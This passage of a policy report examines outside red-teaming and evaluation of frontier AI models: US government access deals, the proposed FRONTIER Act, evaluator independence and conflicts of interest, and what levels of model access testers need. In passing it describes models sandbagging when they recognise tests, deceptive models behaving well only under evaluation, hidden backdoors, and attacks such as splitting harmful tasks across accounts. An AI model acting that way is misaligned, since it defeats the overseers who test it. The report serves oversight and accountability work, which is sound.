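The Commerce Department has had testing agreements with developers since August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give its AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) access to major new models before and after release. Government institutes have used this kind of access to test the same safeguards repeatedly, but the agreements are voluntary, so a developer can leave one without breaking the law.

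On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directed agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are advanced enough to be "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer could offer only two. The designation depends only on cyber capabilities, so the order could miss a model that is unusually good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking.

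The order states that it does not authorize any mandatory licensing or preclearance of models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that the department acted after researchers at Amazon reportedly bypassed the safeguards meant to prevent Fable 5 from performing certain cybersecurity tasks and got it to perform them. Anthropic replied that other public models could already do the same, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. Access to Fable 5 returned on July 1, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity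 and coordinate with the government on future models.

A finding by people outside the developer led to a shutdown within days, a more serious consequence than any that resulted from the red-teaming exercises Feffer and colleagues examined. But the Commerce Department disclosed no specific threat and published no criteria, so outsiders could not judge whether the finding justified the shutdown.

On June 26, OpenAI limited its next release, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch. The administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it.

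Adam Conner tells this story in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), and concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. Conner accepts that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that a developer that has just watched the government shut off a competitor's models will treat a request as an order. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion in June, so the view isn't confined to one side of politics. In October, in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) on the legal website Lawfare, Conner asked whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would matter a great deal to Britain's AI Security Institute.

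Just Security countered that the administration could not lawfully create a permit system without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. This is a good argument about what the order can legally do, but it is less useful to a developer deciding whether to spend months in court while its main product is offline.

"Licensing in practice" seems a fair description of what happened to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, though two cases in one summer do not show how the government will treat every release. The phrase is too generous in one respect, because an ordinary licensing system has published criteria and a way to appeal. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), policy consultant Michelle De Mooy distinguishes between a governance process, which has public thresholds and time limits, and discretion, which rests on relationships and often on politics.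 She accepts that some tests must stay classified but points out that US export rules have long combined secret assessment methods with public thresholds, such as the key length at which encryption software needs review. The government could do the same for AI models. At present it can hold a developer to account, but outsiders cannot tell whether it is doing so for safety reasons.

### What Congress might require of evaluators

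The most detailed bill on outside evaluation is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on July 23, 2026. It would require developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to have an annual compliance audit, as in Illinois. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a private evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department.

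The verifier would check compliance and judge whether the developer's safety measures are adequate, with access to unredacted records at any time. According to PRIA's *FRONTIER Act*, a summary by a policy-tracking service, the verifier would make an assessment at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to respond, and the verifier would then have seven days to give its opinion on the response. If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and up to $10 million per day for defying a suspension.

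The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also gives verifiers a reason to be strict. Under the bill, a verifier loses its license if models it has verified turn out to have inadequate protection, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. Without this rule, a verifier that depends on one large client would be tempted to overlook problems. However, the rule may lead some verifiers to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, making the important ones harder to find.

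The standard that red teams would apply is harder to defend. The bill treats risk reduction as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A red team can estimate how often a safeguard fails, but its training doesn't prepare it to weigh a possible pandemic against faster drug discovery. The developer would have a large advantage in that argument because it knows the most about the benefits.

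The public would see a redacted version of the annual compliance audit. According to PRIA, the verifiers' assessments would be exempt from freedom of information requests. The public might therefore never see the more searching of the two reviews, though it would go to a regulator with real powers. A typical system card, by contrast, informs the public but does not go to anybody who can act on it.

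The bill had not left committee by September, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January. Its prospects in the next Congress have improved, since Democrats won both chambers in November and OpenAI supports the independent audits it would require, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reports. But President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

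The sponsors are also revising how the bill treats state law. The July text would have stopped states from imposing new auditing and transparency duties. The version Trahan's office summarized in November would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Representative Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. His existing AI Kill Switch Act concerns emergency shutdowns and excludes incidents that occur during red-teaming, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

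### Which rules require testing to be repeated

| Regime | Who must be tested | Who picks the tester | Before or after release | Who sees the result | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for signatories of the Code | Models with systemic risk | The developer | Both, with updated reports at least every six months for top models | The AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
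| EU, Article 92 | Any general-purpose model the Commission selects | The Commission | Whenever the Commission decides | The Commission | As above |
| California, SB 53 | Nobody, but large developers must disclose any outside testing | The developer | Disclosure at release | The public, with redactions | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE (from 2027) | As in California | The developer | Disclosure at release | The public, with redactions | $1 million, then $3 million |
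| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Large developers, for compliance | The developer | Every year | The developer gets the audit, and the public gets its safety disclosures | $1 million, then $3 million |
| US voluntary framework | "Covered frontier models", if the developer takes part | The government | Before | The government, and developers and researchers "as appropriate" | None in the order |
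| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Large developers, for compliance, and very large ones, for adequate safety | The developer, from licensed verifiers for the safety assessment | Audit every year, assessment every six months | The Commerce Department, and the public for the redacted audit | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying a suspension |

These differences become clearer when a model changes after release. Suppose a large developer releases a model in January and loosens its cybersecurity filter in April, so that professional defenders get fewer refusals. The change may also help criminals, and the January test results no longer describe the product.

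Under the EU's Code, the developer would probably have to reassess the cyber risk and bring in outside evaluators, unless an exception applied. The Commission could also choose to test the new version itself. In California and New York, the developer would have to publish a new report if the change counted as a substantial modification, but the report could state that no outsider had tested the new filter. In Illinois, an auditor would check some months later whether the developer had followed its own procedures. The executive order provides for access before release but does not address the April change. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would have to make a new assessment within six months. The bill leaves the method to the verifier's approved plan, which could call for attacking the filter or only for reading the developer's records about it.

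## Choosing testers and keeping them independent

Most of the promises and laws described so far let the developer choose who tests its models. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) gives the industry's own reasons for using outside testers. These testers can confirm a developer's safety claims, use methods independent of the developer's, and supply expertise it lacks. The same tester may not suit all three purposes. A virologist who has advised a developer for years may be the best person to think up attacks on its model, but that history makes them a poor judge of the developer's safety claims.

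### Six kinds of tester

Paid contractors are good at getting past safeguards quickly, because they do it all the time and build tools for it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) names Gray Swan and Haize Labs among the specialists. A contractor hired by a developer depends on that developer for both its fee and its access. Contractors also tend to attack one system at a time, and seldom test whether a developer would notice someone splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and spreading them over several accounts. Governments can also appoint contractors, as the US AI Safety Institute did when it selected Scale AI as an outside evaluator. Scale AI argued in *first independent model evaluator for the USAISI* that this arrangement saves the government from building its own testing facilities.

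Nonprofit evaluators often work on one type of risk for years. SecureBio tests for biological risks and Apollo Research for deception. METR, which studies how far models can act on their own, has red-teamed the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. It also spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and concluded that the company's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, but it acknowledges that developers give it access and free model usage, which it needs for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations.

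Government institutes are strongest on weapons and cyberattacks, where they can consult colleagues who have classified information. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, while METR has between 21 and 50 employees. The British and US institutes have both tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release. Government institutes don't rely on developers for money, but they do need developers' cooperation to get access where no law compels it. Governments also struggle to match the industry's salaries, and they may have political reasons to be hard or easy on a particular company.

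Rival developers have the staff and computing power that most outside testers lack, and have probably seen similar failures in their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. In such an exchange, each company needs the other to take part again and can retaliate for a harsh report. A rival also has a commercial reason to make the other's model look bad. This matters less when the rival reports a failure, because outsiders can check it by repeating the attack, but a rival's statement that it found nothing serious is harder for them to judge.

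University groups can study problems that no client would pay them to look for. Academic researchers demonstrated the attack that splits a job over several accounts before anyone discovered it in real use. Princeton's HAL group evaluates AI agents and helped found the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organizations. University groups usually have black-box access, meaning they see only the inputs and outputs an ordinary user sees, and they need the developer to tolerate attacks that break its terms of service.

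Competitions and bounties bring in members of the public, who are good at finding odd, simple tricks that a professional team might not think of. Casey Ellis, the founder of the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, told a 2024 workshop that finding flaws in AI is very similar to finding them in other software, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)* (2024). Participants depend on whoever sets the challenges, as at DEF CON in 2023, and in a developer's own bounty program the developer decides what earns a prize. Contests are also poorly suited to some of the worst risks, because a participant may extract a convincing recipe for a toxin that no judge can assess.

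### How testers come to depend on developers

Suppose a contract pays a red team $500,000 whether it finds nothing or finds fifty ways to get the model's help with a cyberattack. The team may still want next year's contract, and it knows the developer will choose next year's testers after reading this year's report. The same applies to an unpaid tester that needs access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues describe an "implicit pressure" on testers to avoid findings that might lose them their access, and they name evaluators' dependence on developers' goodwill as a weakness of the whole field.

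METR has been unusually frank about its ties to AI companies. In one report, it disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of developers' products give it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). It also disclosed that it shares a research center with some developers' employees, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with AI company staff.

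Weak bargaining power also affects the terms of the work. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days before its release but got only four, so it reduced the scope of its assessment. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators. A tester that refuses bad terms loses its chance to test the model, and the developer can ask somebody else. Testers who publish criticism also have little protection from retaliation. At the 2024 workshop, Deb Raji, who has audited AI systems, listed this among the main barriers.

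There is little direct evidence that these pressures have made AI testers soften their findings. METR's report on Anthropic appeared shortly before Anthropic's planned stock market debut and while the company's chief executive was calling for slower progress, so the timing gives little sign that METR was timid. However, an Anthropic co-founder said many of the conclusions matched his own, so the report was not a hard test of METR's willingness to criticize the company. Softening would also be hard to detect. A red-teamer can stop after 40 attempts when ten more might have worked, or call a result "preliminary", and no reader would know. There is better evidence from financial auditing. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) reports that empirical research there shows such incentives systematically bias findings in management's favor.

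### What happened in financial auditing

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in 2001 after concealing its debts. Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Brundage and colleagues point out that, because of the consulting, Andersen was auditing work it had helped design, and that the firm's internal incentives favored keeping clients satisfied.

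AI testing can go wrong in the same way. A firm that helps a developer build a filter and is then hired to attack it will be judging its own work. Anthropic chose Accenture in September 2026 to evaluate it from inside the company, but Accenture already had a business relationship with another part of Anthropic, promoting its AI tools to corporate customers. NPR found that neither company addressed the possible conflict in its press release. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published by the AI Evaluator Forum that month, would rule out "other significant commercial business" with the developer.

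Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after €1.9 billion on its books turned out not to exist. Its auditor had approved the accounts for years. Brundage and colleagues use the scandal to show how reliance on large clients can distort an auditor's judgment. They also conclude that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, and recommend that an AI auditor either state that it did not look for deception by the developer or get deep enough access to look properly. A red team has the same choice. If it tests the version the developer supplies, it should say whether it confirmed that customers get the same one.

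After the Enron scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which limited the consulting that auditors can do for companies they audit. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect and discipline the auditors of companies listed on US stock markets. The board has helped, but companies still pay their own auditors, and inspections have repeatedly found carelessness and box-ticking. Red teams could fall into box-ticking too, for example by running the same list of known attacks every quarter.

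### Why a 10% limit is hard to meet

Regulators and professional bodies in other fields often treat an auditor's independence as threatened once a single client supplies 10% or 15% of the auditor's annual fees. Accounting firms with thousands of clients can easily stay below that, but a firm that tests only frontier AI would struggle to, because it has only a handful of possible clients.

A hypothetical red-teaming firm earns $10 million a year, all of it from five frontier developers. The table shows two ways the contracts might be divided, and how much the firm would have to earn elsewhere to meet each limit without giving up any of this work.

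| | Equal contracts | Unequal contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | $2 million | $4 million |
| Developer B | $2 million | $2 million |
| Developer C | $2 million | $2 million |
| Developer D | $2 million | $1 million |
| Developer E | $2 million | $1 million |
| Largest client's share | 20% | 40% |
| Other income needed for a 15% limit | $3.3 million | $16.7 million |
| Other income needed for a 10% limit | $10 million | $30 million |

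With equal contracts of $2 million each, the firm has to double its income to $20 million to meet the 10% limit. With unequal contracts, it has to quadruple its income, and three quarters of the new total will come from sources other than testing frontier models. Halving all its prices would not help, since each client's share would stay the same. A firm with no other income needs at least ten frontier clients to meet a 10% limit and seven to meet a 15% limit, even if they all pay the same amount.

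Brundage and colleagues recognize the problem and suggest that AI may need a higher threshold. They add that a firm could stay below it more easily by also serving smaller AI companies or doing other kinds of work. That would favor big consultancies over specialist red teams, and the consultancies are the most likely to sell developers other services too.

The limit also fails to prevent two kinds of dependence. First, a firm can depend on developers as a group. In the equal case, a firm that earned the extra $10 million would comply, but the five developers together would still supply half its income, and it might lose several of them if it had a reputation for harsh reports. Second, people within a firm can depend on a client even when the firm as a whole does not. Enron's $52 million was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of roughly $9 billion a year, but the partners who handled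 the Enron account had the most to lose. A revenue limit is still worth having, but a developer's favorite contractor could meet it, and so could a nonprofit that takes no fees but fears losing access.

### AEF-1 and its gaps

The main standard for evaluators' independence is AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's first standard, titled *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The forum began in December 2025 with eight members, including METR, Transluce, SecureBio and the research institute RAND, and had 12 by November 2026. Evaluators helped write the rules for their own work. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists AEF-1 among the standards its staff contributed to.

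AEF-1 sets conditions for the independence, access and transparency of an evaluation. The evaluator's payment must not depend on the results, and the developer must not control the evaluator organizationally or financially. Evaluators should be free to choose their methods. They must disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence and any stake that the developer or a competitor holds in them. They also complete a checklist covering matters such as the evaluation's scope, limits on access and constraints on publication. The standard advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, so readers of SecureBio's disclosure could tell that four business days was short.

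Adopting the standard is voluntary. The forum's open letter names Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters. A developer that hires a different tester has no duty to follow the standard.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman objects that many of the forum's members have ties to the AI industry through wealthy donors, charitable foundations and staff who move back and forth. A follow-up post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), looks for loopholes in the AEF-1 checklist. One question on it is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left the developer last month or expects to join it next month can truthfully answer no.

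One member of METR's team for the Anthropic assessment was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time, but the answer on the checklist was "No". Bak-Coleman learned of the job discussions from the disclosures section of METR's own report, so METR appears to have revealed more than the checklist question required. He also found that a former OpenAI employee had contributed to a METR report evaluating OpenAI, and he could not find that employment in the report's checklist.

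Bak-Coleman has a similar objection about competitors. AEF-1 bars the developer under test from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly bar a rival from doing so. Anthropic invested in the AI research company Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as an outside assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds shares in Goodfire, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would allow it to do the work.

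These examples show ties, but Bak-Coleman goes too far in calling the resulting evaluations "clearly captured", since he identifies no finding that anyone softened. The loopholes are still real, and some would be easy to close. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months, and AEF-1 could include the same question for evaluators and add one about job offers. Better disclosure would not stop testers from wanting future access, however. If every tester truthfully discloses that it hopes to see the developer's next model, readers will know that all of them have the same conflict, but they will have no tester without it to choose.

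### Changing who chooses and who pays

Other remedies are meant to remove a conflict of interest instead of disclosing it. A cooling-off period makes people wait before they move between a developer and a tester. Brundage and colleagues want one in both directions, because a former employee may be loyal to old colleagues and a tester may be hoping for a job at the developer. Koivula and Tlaie would rotate assessors after a fixed period so that neither side gets too comfortable with the other, though a new red team will need time to learn how the developer's systems work.

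The strongest remedy is to have someone other than the developer choose the tester. A red team appointed by a regulator has less reason to worry about the developer's reaction. The European Commission can already appoint experts this way, whereas under the White House Accord each company hires its own auditor.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a way to keep assessors independent without a regulator. Developers would pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company that invests $19 billion a year would pay about $10 million, and one that invests $100 billion would pay $50 million, roughly what large US companies pay their financial auditors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, and the Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding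 members together.

With a fund like this, an assessor's next contract would not depend on whether a developer liked a particular report. But if contributions are voluntary, developers could reduce them after a bad year, and a fund started by the industry's own association would have to work hard to convince skeptics. The fund also could not give its assessors access to models. A developer that disliked them could supply its model late or tightly limit its use, so the fund's contracts would need to require developers to provide access as well as money.

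Brundage and colleagues consider other sources of money, including insurers, business customers, regulators and an industry-wide levy. Insurers are attractive because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But they would probably care most about losses they have to cover, so a catastrophe that no policy covers could get little attention. Since there is little evidence on how well any of these funding arrangements works, Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular one. They wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, before the industry grew too used to choosing its own auditors.

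Accreditation addresses a different weakness, that anyone can call themselves a red team. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with specialist certificates in fields such as biosecurity. An "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modeled on the PCAOB, would oversee the auditors. It would write standards, subject to a government's final approval, and could fine bad auditors or revoke their accreditation. It could check an auditor by giving a second team the same access and having it repeat the work. This would suit red-teaming well, because if the second team quickly finds serious failures that the first one missed, something was wrong with the first test, even if it is unclear whether the cause was poor skill or a wish to please.

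Accreditation can also protect established firms from newcomers, and several of Brundage's coauthors work for organizations that would be well placed to get it. Brundage and his coauthors propose filling a significant share of the overseer's board with people from outside the AI and auditing industries. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on its workshop about the narrower question of who counts as qualified under the EU's Code of Practice. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly built assessment system could protect AI companies more than people.

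### Stricter rules for the people in charge

The most serious objection to these rules is that they might leave nobody competent to do the work. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organizations worldwide. Brundage and colleagues estimated that dedicated safety evaluation had only a few hundred full-time employees in early 2026. Many experts used to work for a frontier developer and still own shares in it, which they may be unable to sell while the company is private. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, thinks that people with enough expertise will probably have had some contact with the companies.

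The objection is strongest for a few rare specialties and weaker for red-teaming in general, because universities have many people with the right technical skills and no shares to sell. Brundage and colleagues want to train academics for this work, partly because they doubt that the pool of disinterested auditors can otherwise grow fast enough.

One proposed compromise sets stricter rules for the person who leads the work than for the specialists who contribute to it. A lead auditor could not directly own shares in the developer and would have to disclose indirect interests, such as a stake in a fund that holds those shares. Specialists could own shares if they disclosed them. Somebody who had recently left the developer could take on a narrow technical task as a subcontractor but could not lead. The lead would be responsible for the scope and conclusions, and might have to sign the report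 personally, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing.

A lead could still act as a front for a conflicted specialist who does all the real work. Brundage and colleagues reply that this could happen under any set of rules, and that it is one more reason to require a signature. A rule from medicine would be a useful addition. Bak-Coleman cites two US heart associations that let experts with ties to a company discuss a treatment guideline but not vote on recommendations that affect that company.

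The equivalent in a red team would be to let a specialist with a conflict of interest write attacks but not grade the results or decide when to stop. If a chemist who owns shares in the developer gets its model to produce a usable synthesis route, another chemist can confirm that the route works, so the shares hardly matter. They matter more if the chemist reports that 50 attempts all failed, because a halfhearted attempt looks much like a sincere one that failed. The lead should therefore have someone without shares make separate attempts before reporting that the safeguard held.

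## Giving testers access and legal permission

What testers can conclude depends on how much of the model and the company the developer lets them see. A second, independent chemist adds little, for example, if both chemists attacked the wrong version of the model. Uninvited testers first need permission to attack the model without losing their accounts or being sued.

### What each level of access can establish

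Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into three parts: the model itself, information about it, and time. They reviewed published evaluation reports and concluded that outside testers often get too little of each. The table runs roughly from the shallowest access to the deepest.

| Access | What a tester can check | False conclusion without it |
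|---|---|---|
| An ordinary account | Whether a member of the public can get past the safeguards | "The public product is as safe as the version we tested" |
| A version with reduced safeguards | What the model is capable of | "The model can't do this", when it only refused |
| Reasoning traces | Why the model failed or refused | "The model did as well as it could" |
| Token probabilities and fine-tuning | How likely a rare answer is, and whether more training brings out a hidden ability | "It didn't happen in our sample, so it doesn't happen" |
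| Weights and internal activity | Whether the model has hidden behaviors that ordinary prompts did not trigger | "We found no backdoor, so there isn't one" |
| Internal documents | Whether the developer's public claims match its own records | "The company published everything that mattered" |
| Staff | Whether people follow the written procedures | "The company does what its policy describes" |

Black-box access through an ordinary account is useful even to a tester who has every other kind of access, because it shows what customers get. But limits on the number of requests can prevent a tester from making enough attempts to measure anything.

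For capability tests, developers can give testers a "helpful-only" model, trained to answer every request, including harmful ones. Charnock and colleagues class both this and reasoning traces as black-box access, since neither exposes the model's internal workings. But testers can use both to answer questions that they couldn't answer with an ordinary account.

Reasoning traces are the notes a model writes while working toward an answer. If a model fails 40 of 50 questions about growing a virus, its traces may show whether it lacked the knowledge, was following the developer's instructions to avoid the subject, or recognized a test and underperformed on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Only the first explanation is reassuring. Much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading traces, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, by the policy institute IAPS. IAPS warns that competition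 may push developers toward designs that no longer reason in readable text.

Access to token probabilities helps testers assess rare failures. A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability and then picking one. An ordinary user sees only the chosen token. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries, a tester who asks 200 times has about an 82% chance of never seeing it. A tester who can read the probabilities can estimate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear.

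Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on extra examples, is a good way to check a developer's claim that safety training has removed an ability. If a small amount of new training brings the ability back, it was probably still there. Charnock and colleagues consider this check especially valuable when customers can fine-tune the model, since a malicious customer could restore the ability the same way.

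White-box access, the deepest kind of technical access, lets testers read and change a model's internal state. They can then calculate which changes would push it toward a harmful answer instead of guessing at prompts, and they can look for internal patterns associated with lying. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators now need this access because models can increasingly distinguish a test from real use, and a deceptive model could behave well only in the test. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it would use the access itself, but the argument is sound. However, the evidence that white-box methods find more comes mostly from open models. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside tester who had tried these methods on a closed model, so their value for the strongest closed models was still an informed guess.

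The most useful documents cover the model's training data, the tools and instructions it runs with, the developer's own evaluations, and the safeguards. How much detail the developer gives matters as much as which subjects it covers. A developer can give as little as a yes-or-no statement about its evaluations. OpenAI, for example, told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such a statement reveals no secrets and could embarrass the company later if it proved false, but the tester has to take it on trust. A tester who can read full reports and transcripts might discover that the developer published only the results it got with safeguards switched on.

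Sometimes testers review documents instead of running tests. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it fine-tuned the model to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outsiders have the infrastructure to repeat that work, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to assess its methods and results, and it changed the process on their advice. This kind of review is more likely to catch a flawed method than a failure the developer never looked for.

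Talking to staff matters because many risks depend on a company's procedures as well as its model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives examples such as whether a company's monitors cover every place it uses a model, and how the company responds to worrying behavior. A manual can describe a monitoring system that engineers have since switched off because it slowed them down. Embedded assessors are supposed to notice such discrepancies, but Mowshowitz judges in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that OpenAI's assessors get less than the employee-level access Altman promised.

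### What testers get in practice

The best-documented example is GPT-5. According to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI gave outside testers early checkpoints (versions saved during training) and some of its own evaluation results. Organizations testing for cyberattacks and biological risks used the model with and without safeguards, and several others could read its reasoning traces. The post does not name the organizations that got each kind of access, so readers cannot tell from it what access a tester had when making a particular finding.

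Britain's AI Security Institute got considerably more access when it attacked the biological safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, internal policy guidance on biological misuse, and the reasoning traces of the models that monitor for misuse. OpenAI also selectively switched off protections, which helps a red team greatly because when an attack fails against five layers at once, testers can't tell which layer stopped it or whether the other four were working.

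Charnock and colleagues group such arrangements into three access levels. Level 1 includes reduced-safeguard versions, reasoning traces and basic information. Level 2 adds fine-tuning, token probabilities, the responses of safety filters and a detailed description of the developer's evaluation methods. Level 3 adds white-box access, full internal reports and details of the training data. Most of GPT-5's outside testers seem to have had roughly Level 1 access, and the British institute had some Level 2 access. Charnock and colleagues think Level 2 is "clearly within reach" for frontier companies.

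They also think that Level 1 is the least the EU's Code of Practice allows, though they acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation. The Code calls for "appropriate" access, judged partly by "best practice", meaning the techniques that developers generally accept as best. This lets developers influence the minimum they have to meet. If every developer stopped providing reasoning traces, it would be harder to argue that best practice requires them.

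More of one kind of access cannot always make up for less of another. A backdoor, which is a hidden behavior that a secret trigger sets off, can be very hard to find from outputs alone, even for a tester who has read the entire training set. A tester who has only four days will get little use from extra documents. But token probabilities can save some time, because the tester needs fewer samples to reach the same precision.

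By default, OpenAI gives testers only models intended for release, and provides deeper access when an evaluation requires it. OpenAI therefore decides what an evaluation requires. A program meant to hold a developer to account should specify in advance what access testers need to check each of the developer's claims. For example, if the developer wants to claim that its model cannot help a novice make a weapon, the contract should guarantee testers a version that doesn't refuse such requests.

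### The security case against deeper access

Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving testers access. Researchers have shown that token probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its architecture. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a 2024 workshop where Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind discussed attacks that steal parts of a commercial language model. With white-box access, a thief might recover some of the weights. A tester's notes on how to get past a biology filter would be useful to a terrorist, and a dishonest tester could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. People who test for several companies may also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. Supervising testers takes time from staff who are usually preparing a release.

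To protect the model's weights, a developer can build an interface that lets testers run white-box experiments while the model stays on the company's servers. To protect documents, it can have testers read them on site in a supervised room, using company devices and temporary accounts. Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries routinely use escorts, personnel screening and logs of who opened which file. They suggest redacting dangerous details that the evaluation doesn't need and sharing the rest only with testers who have strong security.

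Testers also have information they need to keep private. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives the example of test questions that the developer must not see. If the questions leak into the next model's training data, that model's scores will improve even if its abilities don't. For GPT-5, OpenAI agreed where necessary not to retain testers' data, but testers must still trust the company to keep such a promise.

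A secure enclave reduces the need for trust by running a tester's questions on a developer's model in a sealed computing environment and releasing only the results both sides agreed to share. It hides the model's weights from the tester and the questions from the developer. Charnock and colleagues caution that enclaves still require everyone to be online at the same time, and that privacy tools of this kind need to become more efficient before developers can rely on them for large computations. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, the institute Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, has piloted a way to give auditors secure access to non-public information.

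Charnock and colleagues conclude that developers can probably manage the risks. They rely partly on comparisons with other industries, which work better for trade secrets than for dangerous knowledge. An enclave can keep a tester from copying the weights, but a tester who learns how to make a toxin will still know it afterwards. For the worst biological risks, it therefore makes sense to limit deep access to a few vetted people, even though fewer outsiders can then check their work.

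Security is a weaker reason for refusing access altogether. OpenAI has given outside testers reasoning traces and models with reduced safeguards, so a rival that claims it can't do so safely should have to explain what is different about its systems. In the EU, the Commission can demand even a model's weights, so developers there need a secure way to share them whether or not they give private testers access.

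### Why access is not evidence

AI companies have recently promised outsiders much more access to their operations. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is a useful warning about such promises, because testers can have access and still collect little evidence. Suppose two teams each get a model's weights for four weeks. One runs 5,000 attacks on three types of safeguard, while the other spends most of the month getting its software to work and runs only 60. A developer could truthfully say of either team that "independent experts had white-box access for a month".

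Even a competent team with good access may learn less than it appears to. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, added that results become less certain as testers move from a model to a complete system, and then to several systems acting together. Deeper access can make this worse because it often means testing larger, more complicated systems.

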